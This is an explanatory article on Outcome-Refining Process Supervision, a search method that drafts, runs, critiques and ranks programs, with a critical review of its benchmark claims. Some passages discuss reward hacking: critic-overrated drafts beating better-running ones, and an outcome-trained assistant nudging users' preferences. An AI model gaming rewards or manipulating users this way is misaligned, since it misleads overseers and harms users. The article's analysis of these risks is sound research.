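# Outcome-Refining Process Supervision (ORPS) for code generation

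## Scoring answers and scoring steps in code generation

Outcome-Refining Process Supervision (ORPS) is a method for improving the programs a language model writes without training the model further. The model drafts many programs, a computer runs each draft on tests, the same model criticises the result, and a search procedure carries the best drafts into another round. Yu, Gu and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, introduced the method in December 2024 in *Outcome-Refining Process Supervision for Code Generation*. Their revised version, *Reasoning Through Execution*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. It adds an eighth author, another benchmark and comparisons with more rival methods, and makes a narrower claim to being first. Both abstracts report the same average gains.

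### Two ways to score a solution

Outcome supervision scores only the finished answer. Process supervision scores the intermediate steps that lead to it. Yu and colleagues write outcome supervision as

$$R_{\text{outcome}}(y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]$$

which equals 1 if the output $y$ is correct and 0 if it is not. They write process supervision as

$$R_{\text{process}}(s_1, \dots, s_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{PRM}(s_t \mid s_{1:t-1})$$

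where $s_1$ to $s_T$ are the steps of a solution. PRM stands for process reward model, a model trained to give each reasoning step a score in the light of the steps before it.

Suppose a model must write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. Programmers usually check such a function with unit tests, each of which pairs a fixed input with its expected output. One test might expect 7 from [4, 9, 7], and another might expect 3 from [5, 5, 3]. If the model plans to sort the list from largest to smallest and return the second item, its program passes the first test but returns 5 on the second. $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is then 0, the same score a program that crashed immediately would get. A PRM might give the sorting step 0.9 and the return step 0.2, because the duplicate 5 is still in the list. These scores sum to 1.1, but the 0.2 is the useful part because it shows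 which step went wrong.

Adding up step scores favors longer solutions. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a flawless two-step solution can score at most 2, while a five-step solution with one bad step can score more than 4. Researchers who rank whole solutions have therefore often combined the scores in other ways.

### Origins in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first careful comparison of outcome and process supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. For outcome supervision, they sampled 96 solutions per problem and trained the model on those that ended in the right number. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate worked solutions written by people. Final-answer error was nearly equal, at 23.5% for outcome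 supervision and 22.3% for process supervision.

The two models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, human annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% of those from the process-trained one. One solution reached the right number of face masks using the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". The annotators disagreed considerably, and the ranges around the two error rates overlap, so the gap is less certain than it looks from the averages.

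Uesato and colleagues also trained a PRM, on 9,856 step labels from annotators, and compared it with a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. When each was used to choose among solutions from the process-trained model, final-answer error was 14.1% with the PRM and 14.8% with the outcome-trained reward model. The outcome-trained reward model matched the human step labels (85%) more often than labels of the kind it was trained on (77%). In arithmetic, a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, and recognising a bad step may be easier than computing the answer, which could explain this result. Uesato and colleagues warned that it might not hold in other domains.

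Six months later, a team at OpenAI got a clearer result on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built their main reward models from GPT-4 and used the MATH dataset. Human labellers marked the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, in most cases stopping at the first negative one. The training set held about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and the team favoured wrong solutions that its current PRM rated highly, because those were the most useful for training. The team scored a whole solution by multiplying the step probabilities, which gives the probability that every step is correct. The faulty plan above would get 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and adding steps could not raise that score.

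Lightman and colleagues tested each reward model by Best-of-N, which draws N independent solutions and submits the one the model scores highest. The process reward model (PRM) chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems and beat the outcome-trained reward model at every N. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen in training, the PRM scored 72.9% and the outcome-trained model 63.8%. The two reward models had trained on different data, which could have affected the comparison, so the researchers repeated it with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using their large PRM to label them. Process supervision still did better at every amount of data. They attributed DeepMind's near-tie to scale, because in their own results a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

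Later theory makes the advantage of scoring steps look less fundamental. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) studies reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its own attempts. It proves that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, which can be large in practice. The theorem does not contradict the OpenAI result, because Lightman and colleagues used their reward models to choose among solutions and did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote them.

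Alignment researchers had a reason besides accuracy to care about scoring steps. A system trained only on outcomes may learn to score well in ways its trainers would not endorse. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction, which might nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, the system gets no reward for a later shift in users' preferences, so training does not encourage it to cause one. Requiring people to approve each step also tends to produce steps that people can follow. Lightman and colleagues found that this safer method also performed better in their experiments, so the "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up for safety, was negative. They did not know whether that would hold outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues also cautioned that a model's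 written reasoning need not match the computation that produced its answer.

### Where step labels come from

Human step labels are expensive. Lightman and colleagues collected more than a million labels for a final set of 800,000, and they screened labellers with 30 trial questions before the main phase.

The main alternative replaces the labeller with repeated sampling. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, describe how this works. Take the first $t$ steps of a solution, let a model finish it several times, and count how many of these completions, or rollouts, reach the known answer:

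$$c_t = \frac{\text{correct rollouts from step } t}{\text{all rollouts from step } t}$$

If no rollout from a step succeeds, the steps so far very likely contain an error. Earlier methods ran rollouts from every step. Luo and colleagues, at Google, started at the midpoint instead. If some rollout from there succeeds, the first error must lie in the second half, and if none does, it probably lies in the first half. They then repeated the test on that half, and so on. For a sixteen-step solution with eight rollouts at each point tested, this takes roughly 32 rollouts rather than 128. They also stored the rollouts in a tree for reuse. With the same computing budget, they got 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from the step-by-step method.

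This removes the need for human labellers, but it still requires problems with known answers, and the labels are noisy because a strong model can recover from a bad step and a weak one can fail after a good step. The benefit in the Google experiments was modest. The abstract reports that Gemini Pro rose from 51% to 69.4% on 500 MATH problems, but a plain majority vote over 64 solutions already reached 67.2%. Weighting the votes with a PRM trained on the OpenAI human labels gave 67.6%, so the automatic labels did slightly better than the human ones.

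Researchers have since found other sources of step labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes them from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. For code, *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes CodePRM, which derives them from tree search and the results of running programs. A PRM is still a learned predictor, whatever the source of its labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that such a model is opaque and open to gaming in ways that a programmed check is not. Yu and colleagues raise similar objections to PRMs, and add that reasoning patterns vary between tasks, so a PRM may generalise poorly, and that language models acting as judges sometimes hallucinate.

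### What changes when the solution is a program

A person or model has to read a line of algebra to judge it, but a draft program can be run to get outputs, error messages and timings with little effort. An incomplete program usually can't run, so ORPS, unusually, makes each step a complete draft with the reasoning behind it and supervises the improvement from one draft to the next.

Uesato and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process feedback elsewhere. This rule is hard to apply to code because unit tests are usually reliable but seldom complete. Yu and colleagues give the example of sorting, where a model may write a program that passes every test but takes on the order of $n^2$ operations to sort $n$ items, while better algorithms need about $n \log n$. For a million items, that is a trillion operations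 instead of about twenty million. Outcome supervision still gives the slow program full marks. If a program fails, the result alone does not show whether the fault is in the algorithm, the implementation or a neglected edge case.

This is a fair criticism of a single pass-or-fail result, but outcome feedback can include more detail. A strict time limit would catch the slow sort. A report that the code returned 5 instead of 3 for [5, 5, 3] would nearly identify the bug in the earlier example. The sorting example therefore supports giving the model more detail from each run, but it does not by itself show that scoring the reasoning is necessary.

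Several methods already fed such detail back to the model before ORPS:

- Reflexion has the model write a comment on what went wrong in a failed attempt and then try again with the comment in view.
- LDB adds output from a debugger, including the values of variables partway through the run.
- REx keeps a pool of programs and chooses which to repair next, balancing the most promising ones against those it has tried least.

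Yu and colleagues criticize methods of this kind for repairing code locally, fixing the error at hand without changing the algorithm. A slow sort, for example, remains slow after its bug is fixed. This criticism fits Reflexion and LDB better than REx, which can switch to a different program.

Best-of-N is a cruder way to get variety. For code, it needs no reward model, because it can sample N programs independently and submit the one that does best on the available tests. Success is usually measured by Pass@1, the share of problems for which the submitted program passes all the benchmark's tests. But a later attempt can't build on an earlier failure. ORPS combines variety with repair through beam search, a tree search that keeps only the few highest-scoring candidates after each round. Drafts that use different algorithms can then survive and improve separately, although this isn't guaranteed,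 since all the survivors may descend from the same early draft.

### The claim to be first

In the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues claimed to be the first to show that search trees greatly help with complex coding problems. They also explained their choice of baselines by a "lack of existing process supervision methods for code generation". This was inaccurate, because two months earlier Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) had trained a PRM that scores programs line by line in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, which the ORPS paper lists in its references.

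Dai and colleagues, at ByteDance and Oregon State University, adapted the rollout method to code. Given the opening lines of a program, their model tried up to 20 completions. If any of them passed all the unit tests, the opening was labeled +1, and otherwise −1. They trained a PRM on these labels and used its scores as extra rewards while training a code-writing model with reinforcement learning. Because the scores were summed, a model could collect reward just by writing more lines, so they divided each line's reward by the number of lines. In mathematics, a PRM is wanted mainly to catch answers that are right by luck. Dai and colleagues argued that a wrong program rarely passes several unit tests, so in code a PRM matters more for giving the model something to learn from when every test fails. They claimed to be the first to show that PRMs help reinforcement learning from unit tests, and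 acknowledged that training the PRM still took a lot of computation. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) describes a similar approach that another team developed at about the same time.

In the 2025 version of the ORPS paper, Yu and colleagues make a narrower claim that is easier to defend. They say ORPS is the first "inference-only" process supervision for code, meaning that all the scoring happens while the model works on a problem and no weights change. The ByteDance work does not contradict this, because it trains both a PRM and the model that writes the code. REx comes closer, since it also searches over programs without any training, but it ranks them by their test results and does not score the reasoning behind them. The claim therefore depends on whether a language model's own critique of a draft counts as process supervision.

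## How ORPS drafts, runs, criticises and ranks programs

Whether a model's critique of its own draft counts as process supervision depends on what the critic reads, what it scores and how much its score matters. Yu and colleagues present ORPS as a short algorithm that loops for a fixed number of rounds.

### One round of the search

ORPS builds a tree of states, each recording one draft and its history. A state from round $t$ holds the reasoning so far, the program, the feedback from running it, the outcome reward $\omega_t$, the written critique and the process reward $\rho_t$. The outcome reward is a score the computer calculates by running and measuring the program. The process reward is a score the language model gives in its second role, as critic.

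The search starts from the problem statement alone. Each round has four stages:

1. For every state in the beam, the model writes $N$ new drafts, each with some reasoning and a complete program. The reasoning may propose a small repair, such as a different stopping point for a loop, or a new approach, such as iteration instead of recursion.
2. A computer runs each program on unit tests and measures it. The tests come either from the benchmark or from the model itself. Yu and colleagues allowed at most 15 tests per problem, with limits of 5 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each test.
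3. The critic reads the reasoning, the program and the feedback, writes a critique and gives a score.
4. The search combines the outcome reward and the process reward into a step score and keeps the $K$ drafts that score highest.

The next round starts from those $K$ drafts. After $T$ rounds, the search returns the best draft in the final beam.

The formula for drafting lists only the earlier reasoning, code and feedback as inputs, but the algorithm also adds the critique and both scores to the model's input history for the next round. The text of the critique can therefore influence the next drafts, and its score helps determine which drafts ORPS keeps.

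The loop stops early if any surviving path is "complete", a word that Yu and colleagues do not define. If it means passing every test, the search will stop at a correct but slow program, such as the slow sort described earlier, without trying to speed it up. If it means something else, the search can lose a program that passes every test, because each new beam contains only drafts from the latest round and all of that program's successors may be worse. Keeping a copy of the best draft so far would prevent this with almost no overhead.

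### The number of model calls

The published settings are $K = 3$, $N = 20$ and $T = 5$. Yu and colleagues give the number of model calls per problem as

$$2N(KT + 1) = 2 \times 20 \times 16 = 640$$

The factor of 2 is there because every draft needs one call to write it and another to criticise it. Counting through the algorithm gives a smaller number. The first round has only one starting state, so it produces 20 drafts. Each of the other four rounds expands three states and produces 60. That makes 260 drafts and 520 calls:

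$$2N\big(1 + K(T-1)\big) = 2 \times 20 \times 13 = 520$$

The published formula would be correct if the first round were followed by five full rounds, making six in all. Neither count includes the calls needed to write tests when the benchmark's tests are unavailable.

Either count means a lot of computation for one function. The settings let each call generate up to 1,500 tokens (pieces of words), so the 520 calls could generate up to 780,000 tokens for a single problem. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the search may be impractical when answers are needed quickly or computing power is scarce.

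### The outcome reward

The outcome reward combines several measurements of the program:

$$\omega_t = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \beta_k \cdot \text{normalize}(m_k)$$

Each $m_k$ is one of $M$ metrics, and $\beta_k$ is its weight. Some metrics are dynamic, meaning they are measured by running the program. These are correctness on the tests, execution time, the number of processor instructions, and page faults, which occur when a program needs memory that the system has not yet made ready. An appendix adds branch mispredictions, which occur when the processor incorrectly predicts which branch of the code will run next.

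The static metrics come from the program's text. They are its length, the number of nodes in its syntax tree (the tree of statements and expressions that a parser builds), its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it) and its cognitive complexity (how hard it is to follow, given its nesting and control flow).

Yu and colleagues expect this mixture to steer the search away from brute force, because a brute-force program that passes every test would score poorly on the complexity metrics. This seems to confuse how complicated the code looks, which the static metrics measure, with the complexity of the algorithm, which is how its running time grows with the size of the input. A brute-force program is often short, with few branches, so it may score better on the static metrics than a faster algorithm does. Only execution time and instruction counts can favour the faster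 algorithm, and they differ clearly between the two only if some test has a large input, since a slow sort and a fast one both finish a ten-item list almost instantly.

The outcome reward also depends on how its metrics are weighted, but Yu and colleagues give no values for the weights in their list of settings. If the eight metrics in their main text had equal weights, correctness would make up only an eighth of the reward. A neat program that fails a test could then outscore a clumsy one that passes every test.

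To see what each metric contributes, Yu and colleagues ran the search rewarding one metric at a time and compared the resulting programs with those from a search that rewarded no metrics. In the table below, positive numbers are improvements. Some losses exceed 100%, so the figures are probably differences in normalised scores.

| Metric rewarded | Change in that metric | Change in execution speed | Metrics improved, out of 8 |
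|---|---|---|---|
| Code length | +85.2% | −113.5% | 4 |
| Syntax-tree nodes | +19.3% | −217.2% | 3 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | +178.6% | −22.1% | 6 |
| Cognitive complexity | +203.3% | −67.7% | 5 |
| Execution speed | −23.6% | −23.6% | 6 |
| Processor instructions | +22.5% | −49.9% | 1 |
| Branch mispredictions | +7.2% | −30.9% | 2 |
| Page faults | +71.4% | +10.7% | 8 |
| All eight together | n/a | +48.9% | 8 |

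Yu and colleagues conclude that rewarding a single metric greatly improves that metric but severely worsens the others. In seven of the eight single-metric runs, at least one other metric got worse, and rewarding simple-looking code made programs much slower. But contrary to their conclusion, rewarding speed alone made programs slower, and rewarding only the page-fault metric improved every metric, including speed. Yu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated runs, and these exceptions suggest that the variation may be large.

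The combined reward still looks like the best choice, since it improved all eight metrics and gave the largest gain in speed. But none of those metrics measures correctness, so the experiment can't show whether optimising for speed or neatness reduces the number of correct answers.

### Combining the two scores

The step score is a weighted average of the process reward and the outcome reward:

$$q_t = \alpha \rho_t + \beta \omega_t, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

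The published setting is $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. The 2024 version had no outcome term, so the critic's score alone ranked the drafts, and test results could affect the ranking only by influencing that score. Both versions report the same average gains, so readers can't tell from those averages what the outcome term adds.

Equal weights give the two scores equal influence only if both use the same scale. In a diagram of the method, Yu and colleagues show an outcome reward of 0.74 beside a critic's score of 4, and they mention no rescaling. Without rescaling, one extra point from the critic would add 0.5 to the step score, as much as raising the outcome reward from 0 to 1. If the critic gave only whole numbers, the outcome reward would mainly affect how programs with the same critic score are ranked.

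Yu and colleagues describe the formula as a continuum between the two kinds of supervision, with ORPS becoming pure process supervision at $\beta = 0$, as in mathematics, and outcome supervision at $\alpha = 0$, similar to Best-of-N on a tree. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change only the ranking. At $\beta = 0$, the critic still reads the test results before it gives a score. The algorithm also passes the outcome reward to the critic, so the reward can affect the step score both directly and through the critic. At $\alpha = 0$, the critic's score no longer affects the ranking, but its written comments still guide the next drafts. Removing outcome information entirely would require hiding the test results from the model.

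### Whether the mixed score prevents reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task well. Yu and colleagues claim that their mixed score prevents it, because a model "cannot inflate rewards without corresponding improvements in verifiable execution outcomes". The formula does not support this. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and the search compares two drafts:

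| Draft | Process reward $\rho$ | Outcome reward $\omega$ | Step score $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

Draft A wins even though it did worse when it was run. With equal weights, this happens whenever the critic's preference for a draft is larger than the draft's shortfall in outcome reward. Yu and colleagues recognise that a high process reward beside a low outcome reward is a warning sign, but the algorithm adds the two rewards for such drafts just as it does for any other.

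Unlike a system that trains its model, ORPS never changes the model's weights, so the model can't gradually learn what the critic scores highly. Selection can still have a similar effect. From the second round on, the search picks the top 3 of 60 drafts, and drafts that the critic has overrated are more likely to be picked. The outcome reward reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and it is only as good as the tests, which the model may have written itself.

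A gate, which rewards good reasoning only when the final program passes all its tests, would give a firmer guarantee than a sum. *Posterior-GRPO* (2025), a method for training code-writing models, uses a gate so that a wrong program gets no reward for persuasive reasoning. If neither draft in the table above passed every test, a gate would remove both process rewards and leave B ahead. But in ORPS, it would also remove the effect of the critic's score in early rounds on hard problems, when every draft fails some test and the search most needs guidance. A compromise would be to rank drafts by the number of tests they pass and use the critic's score to break ties.

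### What counts as a step

Each step in ORPS is a complete draft, so Yu and colleagues describe the process they supervise as the "reasoning about outcome refinement itself", meaning the series of revisions that leads to the final program. ORPS supervises intermediate steps in the sense that the critic scores earlier drafts. For example, if the first draft is a slow sort and the second a fast one, the critic scores the slow sort before the final program exists.

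Within a single draft, though, ORPS looks much more like outcome supervision with detailed feedback. The critic sees a finished program and its test results, and gives one score for the whole attempt. Yu and colleagues themselves call the ORPS signal "outcome-level" when they compare ORPS with a method that scores separate lines of thought. Their summary for general readers compares the method to a tutor who tests code while a student is writing it, but a tutor who waits for each complete draft would be a closer comparison.

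ORPS ranks a path by its latest draft alone, so good scores from earlier rounds don't count towards its rank. This avoids the bias towards longer solutions that comes from adding up PRM scores across steps.

ORPS scores reasoning on the hypothesis that better reasoning produces better code. To test this, Yu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write one good and one bad chain of reasoning for each problem in LBPP, a benchmark of 162 hand-written programming problems. GPT-4o then wrote a program from each chain. Good reasoning generally led to better programs, especially on the dynamic metrics, but made little difference to how complicated the code was. However, the bad reasoning was bad on purpose. ORPS needs a critic that can pick the best reasoning from many genuine attempts by the same model, which this experiment did not test.

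### A worked example

Problem 101 of LBPP, the example that Yu and colleagues print in full, shows how difficult the critic's job can be. The program must split a list of whole numbers greater than 1 into as few subsets as possible so that the numbers in each subset share a divisor greater than 1. For [2, 6, 3] the answer is 2, because 2 and 6 can go together but 3 can't join them.

The first ORPS draft takes the numbers in order. It puts each one into the first subset whose last member shares a divisor greater than 1 with it, and starts a new subset if there is none. On [2, 6, 3], it puts 6 with 2 because both are even. It then compares 3 only with 6, and adds it to the same subset because both are divisible by 3. It returns 1, although all three numbers have no common divisor greater than 1.

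The critic gave this draft a score of 3 and noted that tests 5, 8 and 10 had failed. It also wrote, incorrectly, that the approach "ensures that each subset has a GCD [greatest common divisor] greater than 1". It listed empty lists and lists with one number as cases the program does not handle, but the draft already returns the right answers for these, 0 and 1. Its other advice was to make the code clearer and to speed it up by sorting the numbers and going through them once. None of its five numbered points identifies the draft's mistake, which is to assume that a number sharing a divisor with one member of a subset shares a divisor with all of them.

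The model followed the advice. Its second draft sorts the list first, on the false assumption that this puts numbers with a common divisor next to each other. (In [2, 3, 4], the 3 separates the two even numbers.) It also adds the unnecessary checks for short lists. The plan was to go through the numbers once, but the draft keeps the slow inner loop over subsets.

Sorting fixes [2, 6, 3]. The list becomes [2, 3, 6], so 3 starts its own subset and 6 joins 2. Yu and colleagues call the second draft "a correct implementation", but it still compares each number only with the last member of a subset, so it fails on [6, 10, 15], which is already sorted. The program puts 10 with 6 because both are even, then 15 with 10 because both are divisible by 5, and returns 1. The right answer is 2, since no number greater than 1 divides all three.

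The chain-of-thought (CoT) baseline, in which the model reasons in writing and submits one program without search, makes a related mistake. Its program links every pair of numbers that share a divisor and counts the connected groups.

| Program | Result on [2, 6, 3] | Result on [6, 10, 15] |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 2 |
| CoT baseline | 1 | 1 |
| First ORPS draft | 1 | 1 |
| Second ORPS draft | 2 | 1 |

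A correct program could list the primes that divide any of the numbers, then look for the smallest set of them such that every number is divisible by at least one. For [6, 10, 15] no single prime works, but 2 and 3 together do. This is a form of the hitting-set problem, for which no efficient general method is known, so the critic's advice to aim for $n \log n$ time pointed away from a correct solution.

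The test results were more useful than the critique here because they showed that something was wrong. The model probably wrote those tests itself, since the critique mentions a test numbered 10 and LBPP averages about five tests per problem. A test with input [6, 10, 15] and expected output 2 would have exposed the fault in all three programs.

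## What the benchmark results show

ORPS does much better with good tests than with weak ones. Yu and colleagues ran it in two settings. In one, the model wrote the tests that guided the search. In the other, marked "w/ T" in their tables, the search used the benchmark's own tests, which then also graded the submitted program. The main result, an average gain of 26.9% in correctness, comes from the second setting.

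### Models, benchmarks and baselines

The experiments used five models from 2024. Four are open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-Coder 7B, and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder (Qwen 7B and Qwen 14B below). The fifth is OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

The three benchmarks are LBPP (162 problems), HumanEval (164) and MBPP (257). LBPP is the hardest, and its reference solutions average 627 characters, compared with 169 for HumanEval and 130 for MBPP. The problems in HumanEval and MBPP involve writing basic functions, and about a fifth of each benchmark appears in common training data, so a model may have seen the answers. All three have few tests per problem, averaging 5.1 for LBPP, 6.5 for HumanEval and 3.0 for MBPP.

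Yu and colleagues compared ORPS with a single chain-of-thought (CoT) answer, Best-of-N, and the repair methods Reflexion and LDB. Of these baselines, only LDB had access to the benchmark's tests. The table gives Pass@1 on LBPP, in percent.

| Model | CoT | Best-of-N | ORPS, self-generated tests | ORPS, benchmark tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | 46.9 | 45.9 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 32.7 | 49.4 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
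| Qwen 7B | 40.1 | 53.1 | 59.9 | 77.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 53.7 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 88.9 |
| Mean | 41.5 | 55.1 | 58.3 | 76.7 |

With self-generated tests, ORPS beat CoT for every model, by 8 to 24 points. But the average gain from Best-of-N, which has no critic and never revises a draft, was about four-fifths as large.

### Where the 26.9% comes from

Five models and three benchmarks make 15 pairs. Averaging the differences in Pass@1 over those pairs gives the following, in percentage points:

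| Comparison | LBPP | HumanEval | MBPP | All 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPS with benchmark tests, minus CoT | +35.2 | +25.3 | +20.1 | +26.9 |
| ORPS with self-generated tests, minus CoT | +16.9 | +8.3 | +1.9 | +9.0 |
| ORPS with self-generated tests, minus Best-of-N | +3.3 | −0.1 | −2.9 | +0.1 |

The headline figure therefore compares a long search that could see the grading tests with a single answer written without them. When the model had to write its own tests, the gain over CoT was a third as large, and ORPS and Best-of-N scored almost the same. ORPS did better than Best-of-N in six of the 15 model-benchmark pairs, all on LBPP or HumanEval, and tied in one. It did worse in the other eight, including all five on MBPP.

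With Qwen 14B, one CoT answer per problem solved 216 of the 257 MBPP problems, while ORPS solved 196. Yu and colleagues call the MBPP result less concerning because the problems are simple and many have leaked into training data. That may explain why CoT scores are high, but not why searching would lower them. Wrong tests are a more likely cause. Suppose a model writes a test for the second-largest-number function that expects 5 from [5, 5, 3]. A correct program returns 3 and fails, while the buggy one passes, so the search may replace a right answer with a wrong one. The first draft is usually right on easy problems, so there are more correct answers the search could replace.

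Later papers have repeated the headline result without its condition. For example, *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin et al., 2026), a paper on judging unit tests without running them, states that ORPS improves correctness by 26.9% but does not mention the benchmark tests. It also groups ORPS with methods based on reinforcement learning, although ORPS does not train any model.

### Searching with the tests that grade the answer

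When researchers report Pass@1, the model normally can't check its submission against the grading tests. If the search can run those tests, it can keep trying until a draft passes and submit that one. The score would then mostly measure whether the model can write at least one passing program in many attempts.

This is a much easier task. If each draft has an independent chance $p$ of passing, the chance that at least one of $n$ drafts passes is

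$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 260 independent drafts (the number in a full ORPS search) have a 93% chance of including at least one success. Drafts in ORPS are not independent, but the example shows how much repeated attempts can raise the score even without a critic or revision.

The main table lacks the obvious control, which is Best-of-N with the benchmark tests and the same number of model calls. It therefore can't show how much of the 26.9 points comes from the ORPS search and how much from recognising a passing program. LDB was the only other method with the benchmark tests, and it is a poor control. It averaged 60.8% over the 15 pairs, slightly below the 61.8% for CoT. With Llama on MBPP, only 49.4% of its programs ran at all, compared with 72.4% for CoT. A repair method with access to the benchmark tests should not do that badly, so LDB may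 not have been working properly in these experiments.

The setting with benchmark tests is still useful for programmers who already have a test suite and want code that passes it. In this setting, ORPS produced passing code for 64% to 89% of LBPP problems, depending on the model. But a program can pass five tests and still give a wrong answer on other inputs, as the second draft in the subset problem did on [6, 10, 15].

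Hiding some tests from the model would measure correctness more fairly. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *S∗*, which evaluates a method that samples programs, repairs them and then chooses one. They let the model use only public tests and graded the chosen program on private ones. CodeContests, a benchmark of competition problems, has on average 2 public tests and 202 private tests per problem.

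### Running time

The second headline figure is a 42.2% reduction in the running time of the finished programs. This roughly matches the comparison used for the 26.9% figure: averaged over the 15 pairs, programs from ORPS with benchmark tests took about 43% less time than CoT programs. With self-generated tests, the reduction was about 30%.

ORPS has a clearer advantage over Best-of-N in running time than in correctness. Even with self-generated tests, its programs took about 15% less time on average. The reduction was about 20% on LBPP and 24% on HumanEval, but only 1% on MBPP. If the times include programs that fail, some of the improvement may come from avoiding drafts that run until the time limit rather than from finding better algorithms.

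### What running the code and reasoning about it add

Yu and colleagues removed parts of ORPS in turn, using Qwen 7B on LBPP with self-generated tests. The comparison includes CoT and Best-of-N scores from the main table.

| Version | Pass@1 | Problems solved, out of 162 | Running time, relative to reference solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ORPS | 59.9% | 97 | 84.1% |
| Without in-depth reasoning | 55.6% | 90 | 124.5% |
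| Without running the code | 43.8% | 71 | 200.5% |
| Best-of-N | 53.1% | 86 | 117.9% |
| CoT | 40.1% | 65 | 118.6% |

Running the code clearly matters. Without execution, the model still drafted, criticised and searched, but it solved only six more problems than a single CoT answer and far fewer than Best-of-N. Critiques written without execution results are apparently a poor guide, which fits the mistaken critique in the subset example.

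The evidence for the reasoning is weaker. Removing it cost seven problems, and Yu and colleagues give no error bars. For a score $p$ on $n$ problems, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{162}} \approx 0.04$$

or about 4 percentage points, roughly the size of the drop. Both versions faced the same problems, so the comparison is probably more precise than this, but a second run could plausibly halve the gap or double it. The effect on running time is larger. Without the reasoning, programs took about half as long again, so its main benefit may be faster code.

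### Equal numbers of model calls

ORPS makes hundreds of calls for each problem, so it might outperform other methods only because it makes more attempts. *Let's Revise Step-by-Step* criticises tree searches that build solutions piece by piece for using too many tokens, and proposes searching through local revisions of a program instead. ORPS partly avoids this excessive token use because its beam stops the tree from growing faster each round.

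The 2024 version addressed the question by varying the budget for two models on LBPP, and Yu and colleagues reported that ORPS improved much faster than Best-of-N as the budget grew. The 2025 version adds comparisons in which every method gets 100 calls per problem. These are the Pass@1 scores with Qwen 7B:

| Method | LBPP | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 39.5% | 8.5% |
| REx | 54.3% | 13.3% |
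| ORPS | 64.2% | 20.6% |

The comparison with REx is the best evidence for ORPS in the paper. REx also searches over many programs, so it is harder to beat than a single answer. ORPS also spends half its calls on critiques, which leaves only about 50 drafts. It solved 16 more problems than REx on LBPP and 12 more on CodeContests. With so few problems, neither gap would be conclusive alone, but luck is less likely to explain both. ORPS's speed advantage did not extend to CodeContests, where its programs averaged 36.8 seconds and REx's averaged 27.8. Crashes may partly explain this difference, because more of the ORPS programs ran successfully and a program that crashes early takes little time.

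One of these scores is puzzling. ORPS reached 64.2% on LBPP with 100 calls, but only 59.9% in the main table, where the published settings imply more than 500. There are several possible reasons:

- The search with 100 calls may have used the benchmark tests. Yu and colleagues don't make clear which tests guided it.
- The 59.9% dates from the 2024 version, and the search with 100 calls may have used the newer ranking formula with the outcome reward.
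- The difference is only seven problems, so it could be chance.
- A longer search may do harm when the tests are weak, because it has more opportunities to find a wrong program that passes them.

If ORPS had the benchmark tests and REx did not, we could learn little about the search from the gap in their scores. If both had them, the comparison would be fair, but both scores would be inflated. Yu and colleagues also do not state how many programs Best-of-N drew for the main table. If it drew far fewer than ORPS drafted, the near-tie between the two methods is even less favourable to ORPS.

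### A small model with search against a larger one

Yu and colleagues also claim that a 7B model with ORPS can outperform a 14B model without it, and conclude that room to reason can matter more than model size. With self-generated tests, the 7B model did better only on LBPP, where Qwen 7B with ORPS scored 59.9% and Qwen 14B with CoT scored 53.7%. The 7B model scored lower on HumanEval (79.9% against 82.9%) and MBPP (76.7% against 84.0%). It scored higher on all three benchmarks when it had the benchmark tests and the 14B model did not.

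Even on LBPP, the larger model scored higher once it could make several attempts, reaching 61.7% with Best-of-N. Li and colleagues found the same pattern on LiveCodeBench, a set of 511 competition-style problems. With their method, S∗, Qwen 7B scored 54.4%, while the 32B model scored 47.4% with a single answer. But the 32B model reached 55.9% with a simple majority vote, which groups 16 programs by their outputs and submits one from the largest group.

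When models are answering questions, hundreds of calls to a 7B model take far more computation than one call to a 14B model, which needs only about twice as much per token. This is the opposite of how the 2024 paper describes the tradeoff, which is that making models larger takes much more computation than giving them room to reason. The smaller model does need less memory, which may make it the better choice for someone with modest hardware.

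### Self-generated tests as the bottleneck

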